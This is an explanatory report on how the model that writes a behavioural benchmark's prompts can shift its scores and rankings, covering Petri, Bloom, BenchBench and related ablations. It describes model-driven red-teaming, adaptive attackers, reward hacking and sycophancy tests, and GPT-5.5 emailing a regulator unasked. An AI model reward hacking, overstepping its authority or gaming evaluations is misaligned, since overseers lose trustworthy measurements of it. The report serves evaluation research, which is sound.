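# Probe-designer dependence: does a behavioural benchmark measure the models tested or the model that wrote its prompts?

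## How language models came to write behavioural tests, and what can depend on the writer

A behavioural benchmark is a set of tests that measures a language model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. It might count how often a chatbot flatters its user, resists a shutdown or helps with fraud. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used another language model to write the prompts that elicit such behaviour. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a low failure rate may mean that the tested model behaves well or that the other model wrote only easy prompts.

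In this report, a *probe* is a test prompt, or a planned series of conversation turns, meant to bring out a particular behaviour. (Researchers who study the insides of models use the same word for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.) The *designer* is the language model that writes the probes; papers also call it the generator, challenger, attacker, auditor or evaluator. The *target* is the model whose behaviour the benchmark's builders want to measure. The *judge*, which may be a model, a program or a person, scores the target's responses. *Designer dependence* is the extent to which a benchmark's findings would change if another model had written the probes.

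### From finding failures to measuring rates

The practice of having one language model write tests for another dates from early 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write questions and a chatbot answer them, then used a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before it does harm. They used a model to write the questions because paying people to write tests by hand is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. Handwritten sets could still be fairly large, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with 38,961 attacks written by people. But Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions from a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone.

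Those questions drew an offensive reply from the chatbot, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, 3.7% of the time. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's replies were offensive, and in one setting the rate rose above 40%. The chatbot and classifier stayed the same, and the question-writer had also started out as Gopher, so only its training was new. After that training, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked in some form what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Each rate therefore measures the chatbot's offensiveness on one writer's questions, not in general. Perez and colleagues warned that a biased writer would narrow the tests by favouring some topics and groups over others. They generated questions in bulk partly to offset this.

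The problem is tolerable in red teaming, where one good question among thousands is a success. But a benchmark builder wants to measure a rate, which depends on the whole mix of questions.

Anthropic released a tool for each purpose in late 2025. *Petri* (2025) is for exploration. An auditor model takes a short instruction from a researcher, improvises a conversation with the target, and passes the transcript to a judge. Bloom, released in December, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Both are now in routine use. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also used it. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that a non-profit had taken over Petri's development. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card*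 (2026) describes about 4,100 audit sessions per model. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and a variant of it without safeguards conducted the sessions, and Mythos 5 also judged them. People had written most of the roughly 2,100 underlying scenario descriptions, and for those the designer supplied the conversation but not the premise.

Other groups automate more of the work. *Fig* (2026) turns the definition of a behaviour into games that test for it, and *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests from logs of AI agents in real use.

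### One probe from description to score

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole process a probe goes through. A researcher starts with a *seed*, a configuration file that contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and the choice of model for each stage. One of the four benchmarks released with the tool concerns delusional sycophancy, where an AI validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse. Its seed contained two real-life examples and specified five-turn conversations.

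1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and the examples and writes a fuller account of what the test should measure, how the behaviour comes about and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios. One might involve a user who believes that he talks to his pet by telepathy. The scenario sets out the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and an example of how the behaviour might show itself.
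3. **Rollout.** A model writes the actual system prompt and opening message, sends them to the target, reads the reply, and writes the user's next message. In scenarios with software tools it makes up the tools' output too. It stops at the turn limit, or earlier if it decides that the behaviour has appeared.
4. **Judgment.** A judge reads the transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. Another model then writes a report on the full set of transcripts.

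The main measure is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. If 30 conversations in 100 reach 7, the rate is 0.30, whether the other 70 score 6 or 1. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models on each behaviour. For delusional sycophancy, Anthropic reports rates from 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The designer's work covers understanding, ideation and rollout, and a builder can give each stage to a different model. In the released benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 did all three, judged the results, and was one of the 16 targets. Its rate on the self-preservation benchmark was 0.85, which gives little sign of favouritism, though one number can't rule it out.

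There is decent evidence that the pipeline picks up real differences between targets. Gupta and colleagues took ten unusual behaviours, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, and for each compared an ordinary Claude model with a copy whose system prompt told it to behave that way. The instructed copy scored clearly higher on nine of them, but on the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. However, these differences were large and deliberate, and Opus 4.1 conducted the conversations. The experiment doesn't show whether another designer would reproduce a ten-point gap between two ordinary models.

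### Fixed and adaptive probes

Some benchmarks have a *fixed* probe set, which the designer writes once and gives to every target. Others have an *adaptive* designer, which reads each reply before it writes the next turn. Bloom is adaptive by default and may also invent new scenarios on each run, but a researcher can set it to a static single-turn mode where every target gets identical wording. Petri is more adaptive, since its auditor can rewind a conversation to try another approach or write part of the target's reply. In security testing, *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, contrasts the usual fixed pool of attacks with a model attacker that changes its approach after each defence.

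The designer of a fixed set influences the test once, when writing the prompts, and anyone can read them and look for a slant. An adaptive designer influences the test at every turn, so no two targets face quite the same test. If target Y fails more often than target X, Y may be the weaker model, or the designer may have followed up better on Y's style of reply. The designer also decides when to stop. In Bloom runs with a limit of 25 turns, Gupta and colleagues found that the evaluator declared success too soon and ended the conversation in 45% of cases. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional companionship, removes that decision by running every conversation for exactly 20 turns.

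Real users and attackers adapt, and a fixed list of probes misses behaviour that only a second or third attempt would bring out, so fixed probes are not better in general.

### Levels, rankings and patterns

Three kinds of finding can depend on the designer, and any one of them can do so without the others. The *level* is the absolute score, such as a failure rate of 30%. The *ranking* is the order in which the benchmark places the targets. *Qualitative patterns* are conclusions about what brings out a behaviour, such as which kind of pressure works best.

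An example with invented numbers shows the difference between level and ranking. Suppose designer A's probes produce a failure rate of 20% in target X and 30% in target Y, with enough probes that chance doesn't affect either figure. Designer B then writes probes for the same behaviour. The table shows two results B might get.

| | Target X | Target Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
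| Designer B, ranking stands | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Designer B, ranking reverses | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

If B finds 40% and 50%, both rates are 20 points higher than A's, and Y still fails more often than X. This difference is a *designer main effect*, the amount by which one designer's probes raise or lower all targets' scores equally. Whether it matters depends on what the benchmark is for. A company that releases only models with a failure rate under 35% would pass both targets on A's probes and reject both on B's, but a customer choosing between X and Y would pick X with either set of probes.

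If B finds 50% and 40%, the customer's choice flips. But B's average over the two targets is still 45% and A's is still 25%, so the main effect is again 20 points, and comparing the designers' averages would not reveal the flip. It appears in the *designer-target interaction*, the part of a score that comes from the particular pairing of designer and target rather than from either alone. The interaction is the gap between the targets under B minus the gap under A. For 40% and 50%, that is 10 − 10 = 0. For 50% and 40%, it is −10 − 10 = −20 points. Averaged over both designers, X and Y now fail equally often, at 35%, so the apparent difference between them comes entirely from who wrote the probes.

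An interaction doesn't always reverse the models' order. If B had found 40% and 44%, the interaction would be −6 points, but X would still have the lower failure rate. The interaction's size also depends on the scale. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds of failure by 1.71, while going from 40% to 50% multiplies them by 1.5, so the interaction in the first case is zero in percentage points but not in odds. A reversal of the order appears on both scales.

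Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises readers to treat scores as relative, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, and that mix is "largely arbitrary". The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5.1 makes the same point. This is a good reason to distrust absolute scores, but it doesn't show that rankings are reliable. Comparing models cancels any effect the prompt-writer has on all of them equally (a main effect), but not an effect that differs between models (an interaction). Researchers can test whether interactions are large enough to worry about by having a different model write the prompts. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models protect other people's personal information, did this on a smaller set of scenarios. Average accuracy moved only from 74.8% to 73.4%, and the ranking stayed mostly the same.

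Changing the designer can change the pattern of results even when levels and rankings stay the same. Suppose two designers, A and B, each write half their probes to appeal to authority and half to appeal to sympathy. Against every target, A's probes succeed 30% of the time with authority and 10% with sympathy, and B's rates are reversed. Both designers report an overall rate of 20% and the same order of targets, but they disagree about which pressure works better. Published patterns could also depend on the designer. Gupta and colleagues report that more forceful, persuasive or manipulative behaviour by the evaluator did not help bring out self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to choose the option that favours itself. Persuasion may have no effect on this bias, or the evaluator may not have been very persuasive.

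### Judge bias and sensitivity to wording

Judge bias arises after the conversation is over. To isolate it, a researcher keeps the transcript fixed and changes the judge, or changes what the judge is told about the transcript. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, which graded the same examples of bad conduct about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that a Claude model had produced them. To isolate designer dependence, the researcher instead keeps the judge fixed and changes the probes. Designer dependence can exist even without a judge. In *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on understanding human movement in video, the answers are derived from annotations under set rules. *SOMA* still raises the concern that the phrasing of its questions might favour models related to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote them and was also among the models tested. When one model both writes the probes and judges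 the results, as Opus 4.1 did for Bloom, researchers cannot separate the two effects from the scores alone.

Sensitivity to wording is a property of the target model, whose answer changes when the same question is phrased or formatted differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, deals with this variation by preserving the questions and intended answers and making the formatting around them explicit. A designer also sets the topic, the character of the user and the kind of pressure, which stay the same when a probe is paraphrased. Since a new designer brings new wording as well, some of the difference between two designers' results will come from wording sensitivity. Having one designer paraphrase its own probes gives a rough estimate of how much.

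### Why builders use one designer anyway

The main reason to use only one designer model is the expense of adding a second. In *CompanionBench* the conversations cost $736 for Chinese and $675 for English, and judging cost little by comparison. The team could add judges after the main experiment because each new judge reads the existing transcripts. A second designer, however, requires a fresh set of conversations with every target. Bloom's four released benchmarks come to 19,200 conversations (four behaviours, 16 models, 300 each), and repeating them in full with another designer would mean 19,200 more. Speed is also much of the appeal of these tools, and Anthropic says that the four benchmarks took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

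The other reason is consistency. With a single designer and a published seed, a builder can add a new target next year and compare it with the old ones on roughly equal terms. A designer's instructions also take a lot of tuning. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal, and Anthropic revised its prompt many times. A model given the role later may do badly because the instructions were not tuned for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as auditor, mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts and made a malformed tool call in about 30%. A low failure rate from such an auditor is weak evidence about the target, and about how well Gemini would design probes with instructions that suited it.

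When a benchmark uses a single designer, the most capable model available may not be the best choice. *BenchBench* (2026) scored models both as writers of test questions and as answerers, and found only a moderate rank correlation, about 0.37, between the two abilities.

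## How the designer's identity gets into a score

A designer can influence a score in at least seven ways. Some mostly shift all models' scores by a similar amount (main effects), while others affect some models more than others (interactions) and so can change the ranking.

### Skill at writing hard probes

If one designer is better at thinking up effective pressure, every target should fail more often on that designer's probes. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this in an experiment with Petri. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested two targets on coding tasks, with 20 conversations per pairing. Three other models scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, here using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, and sycophancy, here supporting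 a bad code change under pressure from the user.

| Designer | Reward hacking, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reward hacking, Grok 4.5 | Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 | 7.40 | 2.35 |

On reward hacking, Grok's probes raised both targets' scores compared with GPT-5.6's probes, by 2.2 and 3.1 points. The scores from GPT-5.6's probes are so near the bottom of the scale that they could hardly have separated the targets. Grok's probes put DeepSeek ahead, but the order is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two targets overlap. On sycophancy, switching the designer from GPT-5.6 to Grok raised DeepSeek's score by 1.7 points and lowered Grok's own score by 1.0, whereas a designer that was simply more skilful should have raised both. As a result, the designers' averages differ by only 0.35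 points, but the gap between the targets more than doubles.

Skill also depends on the information the designer receives about the test. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, along with that benchmark's abstract, GPT-5.6's reward-hacking score for Grok rose from 1.70 to 6.12. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. GPT-5.6 could evidently write effective probes for this behaviour but didn't do so from the basic instructions. When the auditors instead received a real codebase for inspiration, both designers' averages fell to about 1.5 and the difference between them disappeared. The benefit of the transcripts also disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in other terms. The apparent effect of the designer model is therefore a combined effect of the model and its instructions.

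Sometimes the choice of designer barely changes the score. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tested whether logit tilting, which brings out behaviour by adjusting the scores a model gives to possible next words, could make a small Qwen model encourage self-harm. Replacing Gemma 4 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scenario writer lowered the success rate from 99.5% to 97.7% with one judge and from 96.0% to 89.6% with another. Nearly every conversation succeeded with either writer, so there was little room for a difference to show.

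The largest body of evidence on designers' skill comes from *BenchBench*, which mainly tests knowledge and reasoning and so is only indirect evidence about behavioural tests. It first condenses an existing benchmark into a "domain card", an outline of topics, terms and constraints. Designers then write new questions from the card, with quotas for difficulty, format and the share of adversarial questions, and a panel of models answers them. The nine variants cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), and some are in Chinese or include images. Six designers wrote for all nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast joined them for computer science in English. The panel had ten models, plus the same two for that variant. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the quality checks, and the panel gave about 152,000 graded answers to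 these.

The designer had a modest effect on average scores. On questions with objectively checkable answers, the panel's average accuracy ranged from 80.8% on Qwen3-Next's questions to 85.7% on Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash's. The correlation between writing and answering ability was 0.37, but this is a rough figure because at most eight models did both. Writing ability is also not a single quantity, since Qwen3-Next's questions were the best of the six designers' at separating strong from weak models on computer science in Chinese, but the worst when *BenchBench* pooled all the variants.

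*BenchBench* used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking from each designer's questions with a reference ranking, taken either from the original benchmark or from the combined results. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 36 and disagree on 9, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Agreement varied sharply by variant, and only some variants gave a stable ranking regardless of who wrote the questions. A reference built from the combined results makes agreement look somewhat better than it is, because it includes results from each designer's own questions.

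### Style and assumptions about testing

The prompts a language model writes reflect its writing habits and what it has learned about how safety tests look. Builders often write instructions to counter these influences. The designer's prompt in *SSP-Bench* (2026) requires direct requests of one to three sentences, without role-play, because "Real users type concise requests, not essays." But instructions don't fully control what designers write. Even under quotas, the designers in *BenchBench* produced different mixes of multiple-choice and open questions, which changed how many answers a model had to grade.

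Style can change a ranking when targets have different weaknesses. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor but changed how it wrote. It drafted several candidate messages for each turn, a copy of the target critiqued their realism, and the one that looked most like real use went into the conversation. The audits became less overt, more gradual and longer for every target. Petri's general score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

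The transcripts suggest why. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and could reach no one in charge. The realistic audits no longer created that situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through internal channels. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatantly harmful requests but went along more often with harm embedded in routine work. A blunt designer and a subtle one could therefore produce opposite rankings of these two models, each correct for the situations its designer created. One complication is that each target criticised its own audits, and GPT-5.5's criticism more often steered the auditor away from the assigned topic. However, its score also fell in the audits that stayed on topic.

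Anthropic saw a smaller effect when it made Petri's scenarios more realistic for version 2.0. Most of the models tested misbehaved at broadly similar rates to before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Some of these models seem to have missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and were surrounded by mundane material.

### Faulty probes that look hard

A model can fail a probe because the probe is ambiguous or wrong. *BenchBench* removed questions when automatic checks or a judge found that they broke the rules, had an incorrect answer key or allowed more than one reading. The share removed ranged from 3.5% of the questions written by GPT-5 mini to 14.1% of those written by Qwen3-Next. Asking for difficult questions seems to have made the problem worse. 18.5% of the adversarial questions failed the checks, against 8.1% of the standard ones, although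 the instructions required both kinds to be unambiguous.

The adversarial questions that survived lowered the accuracy of the stronger models by very different amounts, depending on the designer and the variant. Qwen3-Next's Chinese-language questions on theory of mind, for example, lowered it by 62.1 points. *BenchBench* treats such a drop as evidence of good design only if the questions also discriminate, that is, if models that do well on the rest of the test are more likely to get them right.

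Designers with more invalid questions tended to write less discriminating ones, with a Pearson correlation of about −0.62. *BenchBench* attributes this to noise from ambiguous questions, which is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence. It can be reproduced from the pooled figures for six designers, and six points give a 95% interval from about −0.95 to 0.38. It also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest invalid questions and the highest discrimination. Among the other five designers, the correlation is only about −0.15. The automatic checks are also open to doubt. Two people reviewed 146 questions, and at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five of them, too few to show whether the checks and the reviewers agreed about which designers wrote more flawed questions.

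Faulty probes are harder to spot in a behavioural test because there is often no answer key. If a designer writes a sycophancy probe in which the user is right, a careless judge may count a target's correct agreement as a failure. As an invented example, suppose that targets X and Y fail 10% and 20% of valid probes, and that a fifth of all probes are faulty. If each target is marked as failing half of the faulty probes, their overall failure rates become 18% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the benchmark needs more probes to detect it. But if X is marked as failing 80% of the faulty probes, because it readily agrees with users who are right, and Y only 20%, the overall rates become 24% and 20%, and X ranks below Y despite behaving better.

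### Refusals and restraint

Safety training can make a model refuse to write the probes for a safety test. Slater and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied harmful compliance, where a coding agent follows harmful instructions hidden among ordinary ones. A safeguard flagged their requests to GPT-5.6 as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, except when the auditor had a codebase to work from. They had to leave GPT-5.6 out of the analysis for that behaviour. Where both auditors produced data, their estimates of how often DeepSeek complied differed widely.

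A benchmark's score depends on how it records the designer's refusals to write probes. If a target fails 30% of its probes, but the designer refuses to write 30 out of 100 and the software counts those as passes, the reported failure rate is 21%. Excluding the refused probes restores the 30%, but only for the milder probes that remain. A similar error to counting refusals as passes occurred in one of the sycophancy conversations in the experiment by Slater and colleagues. Grok, as auditor, wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so no audit took place, yet the target received the best possible score.

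The designer's refusals lower scores overall, but with a fixed probe set they change the ranking only if the targets differ mainly on the missing probes. An adaptive designer could distort the results more, because it may decline to continue when a target readily gives dangerous details, and the worst-behaved target then gets the shortest test. If the designer softens a request instead of refusing, the change is harder to detect because it leaves no error in the log.

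Developers can get round much of this. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025) used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4, without the usual safety constraints, as the auditor, and both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models. Independent researchers often have no such access. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers' refusals limit what their security benchmark can discover, and they recommend adding human testers, who can pursue strategies that models are trained to refuse.

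### Keeping the probes that a model failed

Builders who want a harder test often try candidate probes on a model and keep the ones it fails, which makes that model look bad. Suppose models A and B each fail 20% of the candidates, and their failures are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the probes that A failed, A's failure rate on the finished test is 100% and B's is still 20%. This gap comes entirely from the selection. In practice it would be smaller, because A might pass some of the probes on a second try and models often share weaknesses.

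Researchers studied this problem before language models wrote many tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used AFLite, an algorithm that filters a dataset against an "adversary" model. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, using the adversary's internal representation of each example. It discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The study applied AFLite with 18 adversaries to four datasets of language understanding and common sense.

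Stronger adversaries left harder examples. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The order of the models changed with the adversary. Some of this reordering was chance, because when all scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. But chance doesn't explain why nearly every model fell in the ranking, and none rose, when the adversary shared its base model. Human annotators also disagreed most on the surviving examples, so filtering for difficulty had selected contentious items too.

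Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in datasets where people wrote questions to fool a particular model. In the later rounds of one of these, ANLI, the targeted model scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance. Only a few such datasets existed, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from them.

Later work separates the effect of the edits from the effect of the selection. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) made small changes to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and gave the edited questions to three open models of similar size. Ordinary attacks lowered all three models' accuracy, and the difference between the attacked model and the others rarely exceeded five percentage points. The researchers then required each edit to make one model answer wrongly while the others still answered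 correctly. These selective attacks could change the models' ranking.

Milder forms of selection are common in behavioural testing. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks in its GPT-5.1 system card around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Anthropic suggests testing draft Petri scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Jain and colleagues note that they calibrated their scenarios with GPT models, which may have influenced the weaknesses their benchmark covers. In the exercise with OpenAI, Bowman and colleagues included hand-built scenarios Anthropic designed with Claude's known problems in mind. None of these choices is unreasonable, since a test that every model passes is useless. But they put a model whose failures helped to choose the probes at a disadvantage to one whose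 failures didn't.

### Feedback during the test

An adaptive designer sees what works and does more of it. In an extreme case, the question-writer that Perez and colleagues trained came to mention invisibility in most of its questions. Adaptation can also have a large effect on success rates within a single test. Jain and colleagues had three models attack one another in simulated security tasks, with up to 15 rounds per contest. In the first round alone, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time. After 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising.

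Repetition alone could produce much of that increase. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time. To separate repetition from learning, Jain and colleagues showed some attackers in three of the scenarios their earlier attempts and the replies, while others started afresh each time. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests with the history and none of 36 without it, though they had just as many tries. In these scenarios, then, the result depended on how well the attacker used feedback, and designers presumably differ in that skill.

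Feedback also fits the probes to the target. Jain and colleagues saved the message sequences from 62 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The replayed messages worked in 67.2% of trials on the original target, but in only 11.8% on other targets. A builder who collected successful probes from adaptive conversations with one model and then used them as a fixed test would penalise that model heavily, for the same reason that filtering does. Giving every target its own adaptive test removes this unfairness, though uneven follow-up by the designer can still affect the ranking.

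The builder's choice of which attempt to report similarly affects the level of the scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns across several branches of a conversation, instead of 30 turns in one branch, and the most concerning branch scored higher than the ordinary audit for all three targets they tried. A designer that explores more widely would raise this maximum score even if its typical probe were no better.

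### Replacement by a newer version

Tests that run for years outlast the models that write them. For example, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as Petri's auditors for the results it published with version 2.0, but had moved to Claude Mythos 5 by the time it assessed Mythos 5.1. Jain and colleagues point out that models accessed over the internet and their default settings can change, so a designer may not stay the same even if its name does.

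This means that failure rates from different years can't be compared directly if the designer has changed. Suppose last year's target failed 30% of the probes written by last year's designer, and this year's target fails 20% of the probes written by a new one. The ten-point improvement could come from the change of target or the change of designer. Testing last year's target with the new designer would help to separate the two. If the old target also fails 20% of the new probes, there is no sign of progress, and if it fails 40%, the improvement on those probes is 20 points. Rankings within one year are safer, provided every target is tested with the new designer, but they can also differ from the previous year's if the new designer's probes test for different weaknesses.

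A new designer often comes with new instructions and software, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in scores. In the exercise with OpenAI, Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 did better than the Claude 4 models on many measures when the helpful-only Opus 4 conducted long conversations from prepared scenarios. They found no such advantage with a second auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose its own topics and made many short attempts. The auditor's model, instructions and conversation length all differed, so the change in results can't be attributed to the designer alone.

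## Replacing the designer and comparing the results

A researcher can find out how much a benchmark's results depend on the designer by having a different model rewrite some of the probes, changing nothing else, and comparing the scores. This is a *designer ablation*, also called a cross-generator ablation or a multi-generator replication. Done well, it avoids the ambiguity in Bowman and colleagues' results for o3, but most published ablations retain some of it.

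### The procedure

1. Choose the claim to test, and decide in advance what result would count against it. "Model X fails less often than model Y" needs a different comparison from "model X fails less than 35% of the time".
2. Draw items at random from the full set, with enough from each category if the benchmark reports categories separately. Picking the most striking probes would bias the result, because a new version of an unusually effective probe will usually be less effective, whoever writes it.
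3. Give a designer from another developer the same instructions, examples and sampling settings. A model from the same developer may share the first designer's habits.
4. Keep the targets, the judge, the scoring rubric and the validity filters the same, and record how many probes from each designer the filters reject.
5. Run every target on both versions of the drawn items, and compare levels, rankings and patterns separately.

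The last step compares both versions of the same items because the drawn items may be easier or harder than the rest. Comparing the new probes with the published score for the whole benchmark would mix that difference in difficulty with the designer's effect.

Using the same instructions can put the new designer at a disadvantage, since builders tune them for the original one. An ablation with unchanged instructions shows the effect of replacing the model in an existing pipeline. To measure the new designer's best performance, the researcher would have to tune the instructions for it and run the comparison again.

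The researcher also has to decide how much of the designer's work to replace. If the new model conducts conversations from the old designer's scenarios, the comparison doesn't measure any effect of the choice of scenarios.

### A second set from the original designer

A new set of probes would give somewhat different results even if the original designer had written it. Designers usually generate text with some randomness, so the same instructions produce different scenarios each time, and the targets' answers vary too. An ablation can control for this by having the original designer write a second set for the same items from the same instructions, but most ablations omit this step.

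In the invented example below, target X scores ten points higher than target Y on designer A's original probes, but the two are almost level on designer B's. The last two rows show two possible results for A's second set of probes.

| | Target X | Target Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A, original set | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Designer B | 27% | 28% | +1 point |
| Designer A, second set, gap returns | 21% | 30% | +9 points |
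| Designer A, second set, gap shrinks | 25% | 27% | +2 points |

If the gap returns in A's second set, the change under B probably comes from the designer. If it shrinks to two points, the original ten-point gap was mostly an accident of the first set of probes, and B's result is not unusual. Published benchmarks are at risk of this second outcome because builders often revise a test until it separates the models. Some of the separation in the published set may therefore be due to luck, which a new set won't repeat.

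The control also works for rankings. If A's two sets agree only loosely on the order of the targets, loose agreement between A's sets and B's is not evidence of designer dependence.

Gupta and colleagues measured some of this variation for Bloom by running each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores barely changed between runs for scenarios with very high or very low averages, while scenarios with averages in the middle could score high or low. Minor rewrites of the scenarios produced a similar pattern. The control therefore matters most when a behaviour appears in some of a target's conversations but not in others.

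### Why paraphrasing is a weaker test

Having the second model paraphrase the old probes takes less work than having it write new ones, but the situations stay the same. Suppose a sycophancy probe features a man who has put his savings into a bad business plan and wants approval. A paraphrase still has the man, the savings and the plan. If the second model had started from the instructions alone, it might have invented a student who defends a wrong proof by citing her professor.

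Paraphrasing the prompts shows whether a ranking depends on their wording. Even if the ranking stays the same, it could still depend on the choice of situations. Most published ablations change more than the wording but don't redesign the prompts from scratch.

### How far levels move

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these ablations. Its benchmark tests how well target models work as judges. Each of the 2,092 basic items has a question, a correct answer and a flawed answer, and the target must pick the better answer. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers and planted one error in each: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification.

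For the ablation, Li and colleagues drew 200 items, 50 for each kind of error, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers. They kept the questions, the correct answers, the instructions and the filter, in which GPT-4o rated how subtle each error was and sent obvious ones back for another attempt. Seven models judged both versions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

All seven models did worse on Claude's version on all five measures, by an average of 17.8 percentage points over the 35 comparisons. The table shows the results for each measure, and its last column gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two versions, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

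| Measure | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 32.6 points | 22 and 40 | 1.00 |
| Reversed logic | 13.1 points | 3 and 24 | 0.91 |
| Overstated claims | 11.6 points | 5 and 26 | 0.84 |
| Missing qualifications | 8.9 points | 4.9 and 16 | 0.25 |
| Right in both orders | 22.7 points | 12.5 and 34.2 | 0.93 |

Li and colleagues conclude that absolute scores depend on the designer, and their results support this. They report no second set of prompts from GPT-4o, which would show how much scores change when the same designer writes new prompts. New prompts alone are very unlikely to lower seven models' accuracy on invented facts by an average of 33 points, but they could more plausibly explain much of the 8.9-point drop on missing qualifications.

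The filter did not keep the difficulty constant. GPT-4o rated the subtlety of Claude's errors at 3.88 out of 5 on average, against 3.82 for those in the original benchmark. A benchmark builder relying on these ratings would have concluded that the two versions were about equally hard and missed the difference.

The drop doesn't prove that Claude hides errors better, either. GPT-4o had written both answers in many of the original pairs. In the new pairs Claude wrote the flawed answer, and some targets may have chosen it because they preferred Claude's prose. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on 67% of the full benchmark's invented-fact items. If the 50 drawn items were typical, its 37-point drop takes it to about 30%. A model that merely overlooked the errors would be guessing and score about 50%, so something about the flawed answers must have attracted it, perhaps their style or their extra detail.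 Having Claude rewrite the correct answers too would help separate these explanations.

Changing the designer can also make a test easier. For *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 19,508 questions. A third of them mention an invented term, such as the "Turbo-jump dribble" in basketball, alongside a real one. A target passes such a question if it doesn't treat the invented term as real and uses the real one properly. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B both passed less than 6% of the time. When Llama 2 70B repeated the process, making up 20 new terms and writing 180 questions, both targets did better on the new questions.

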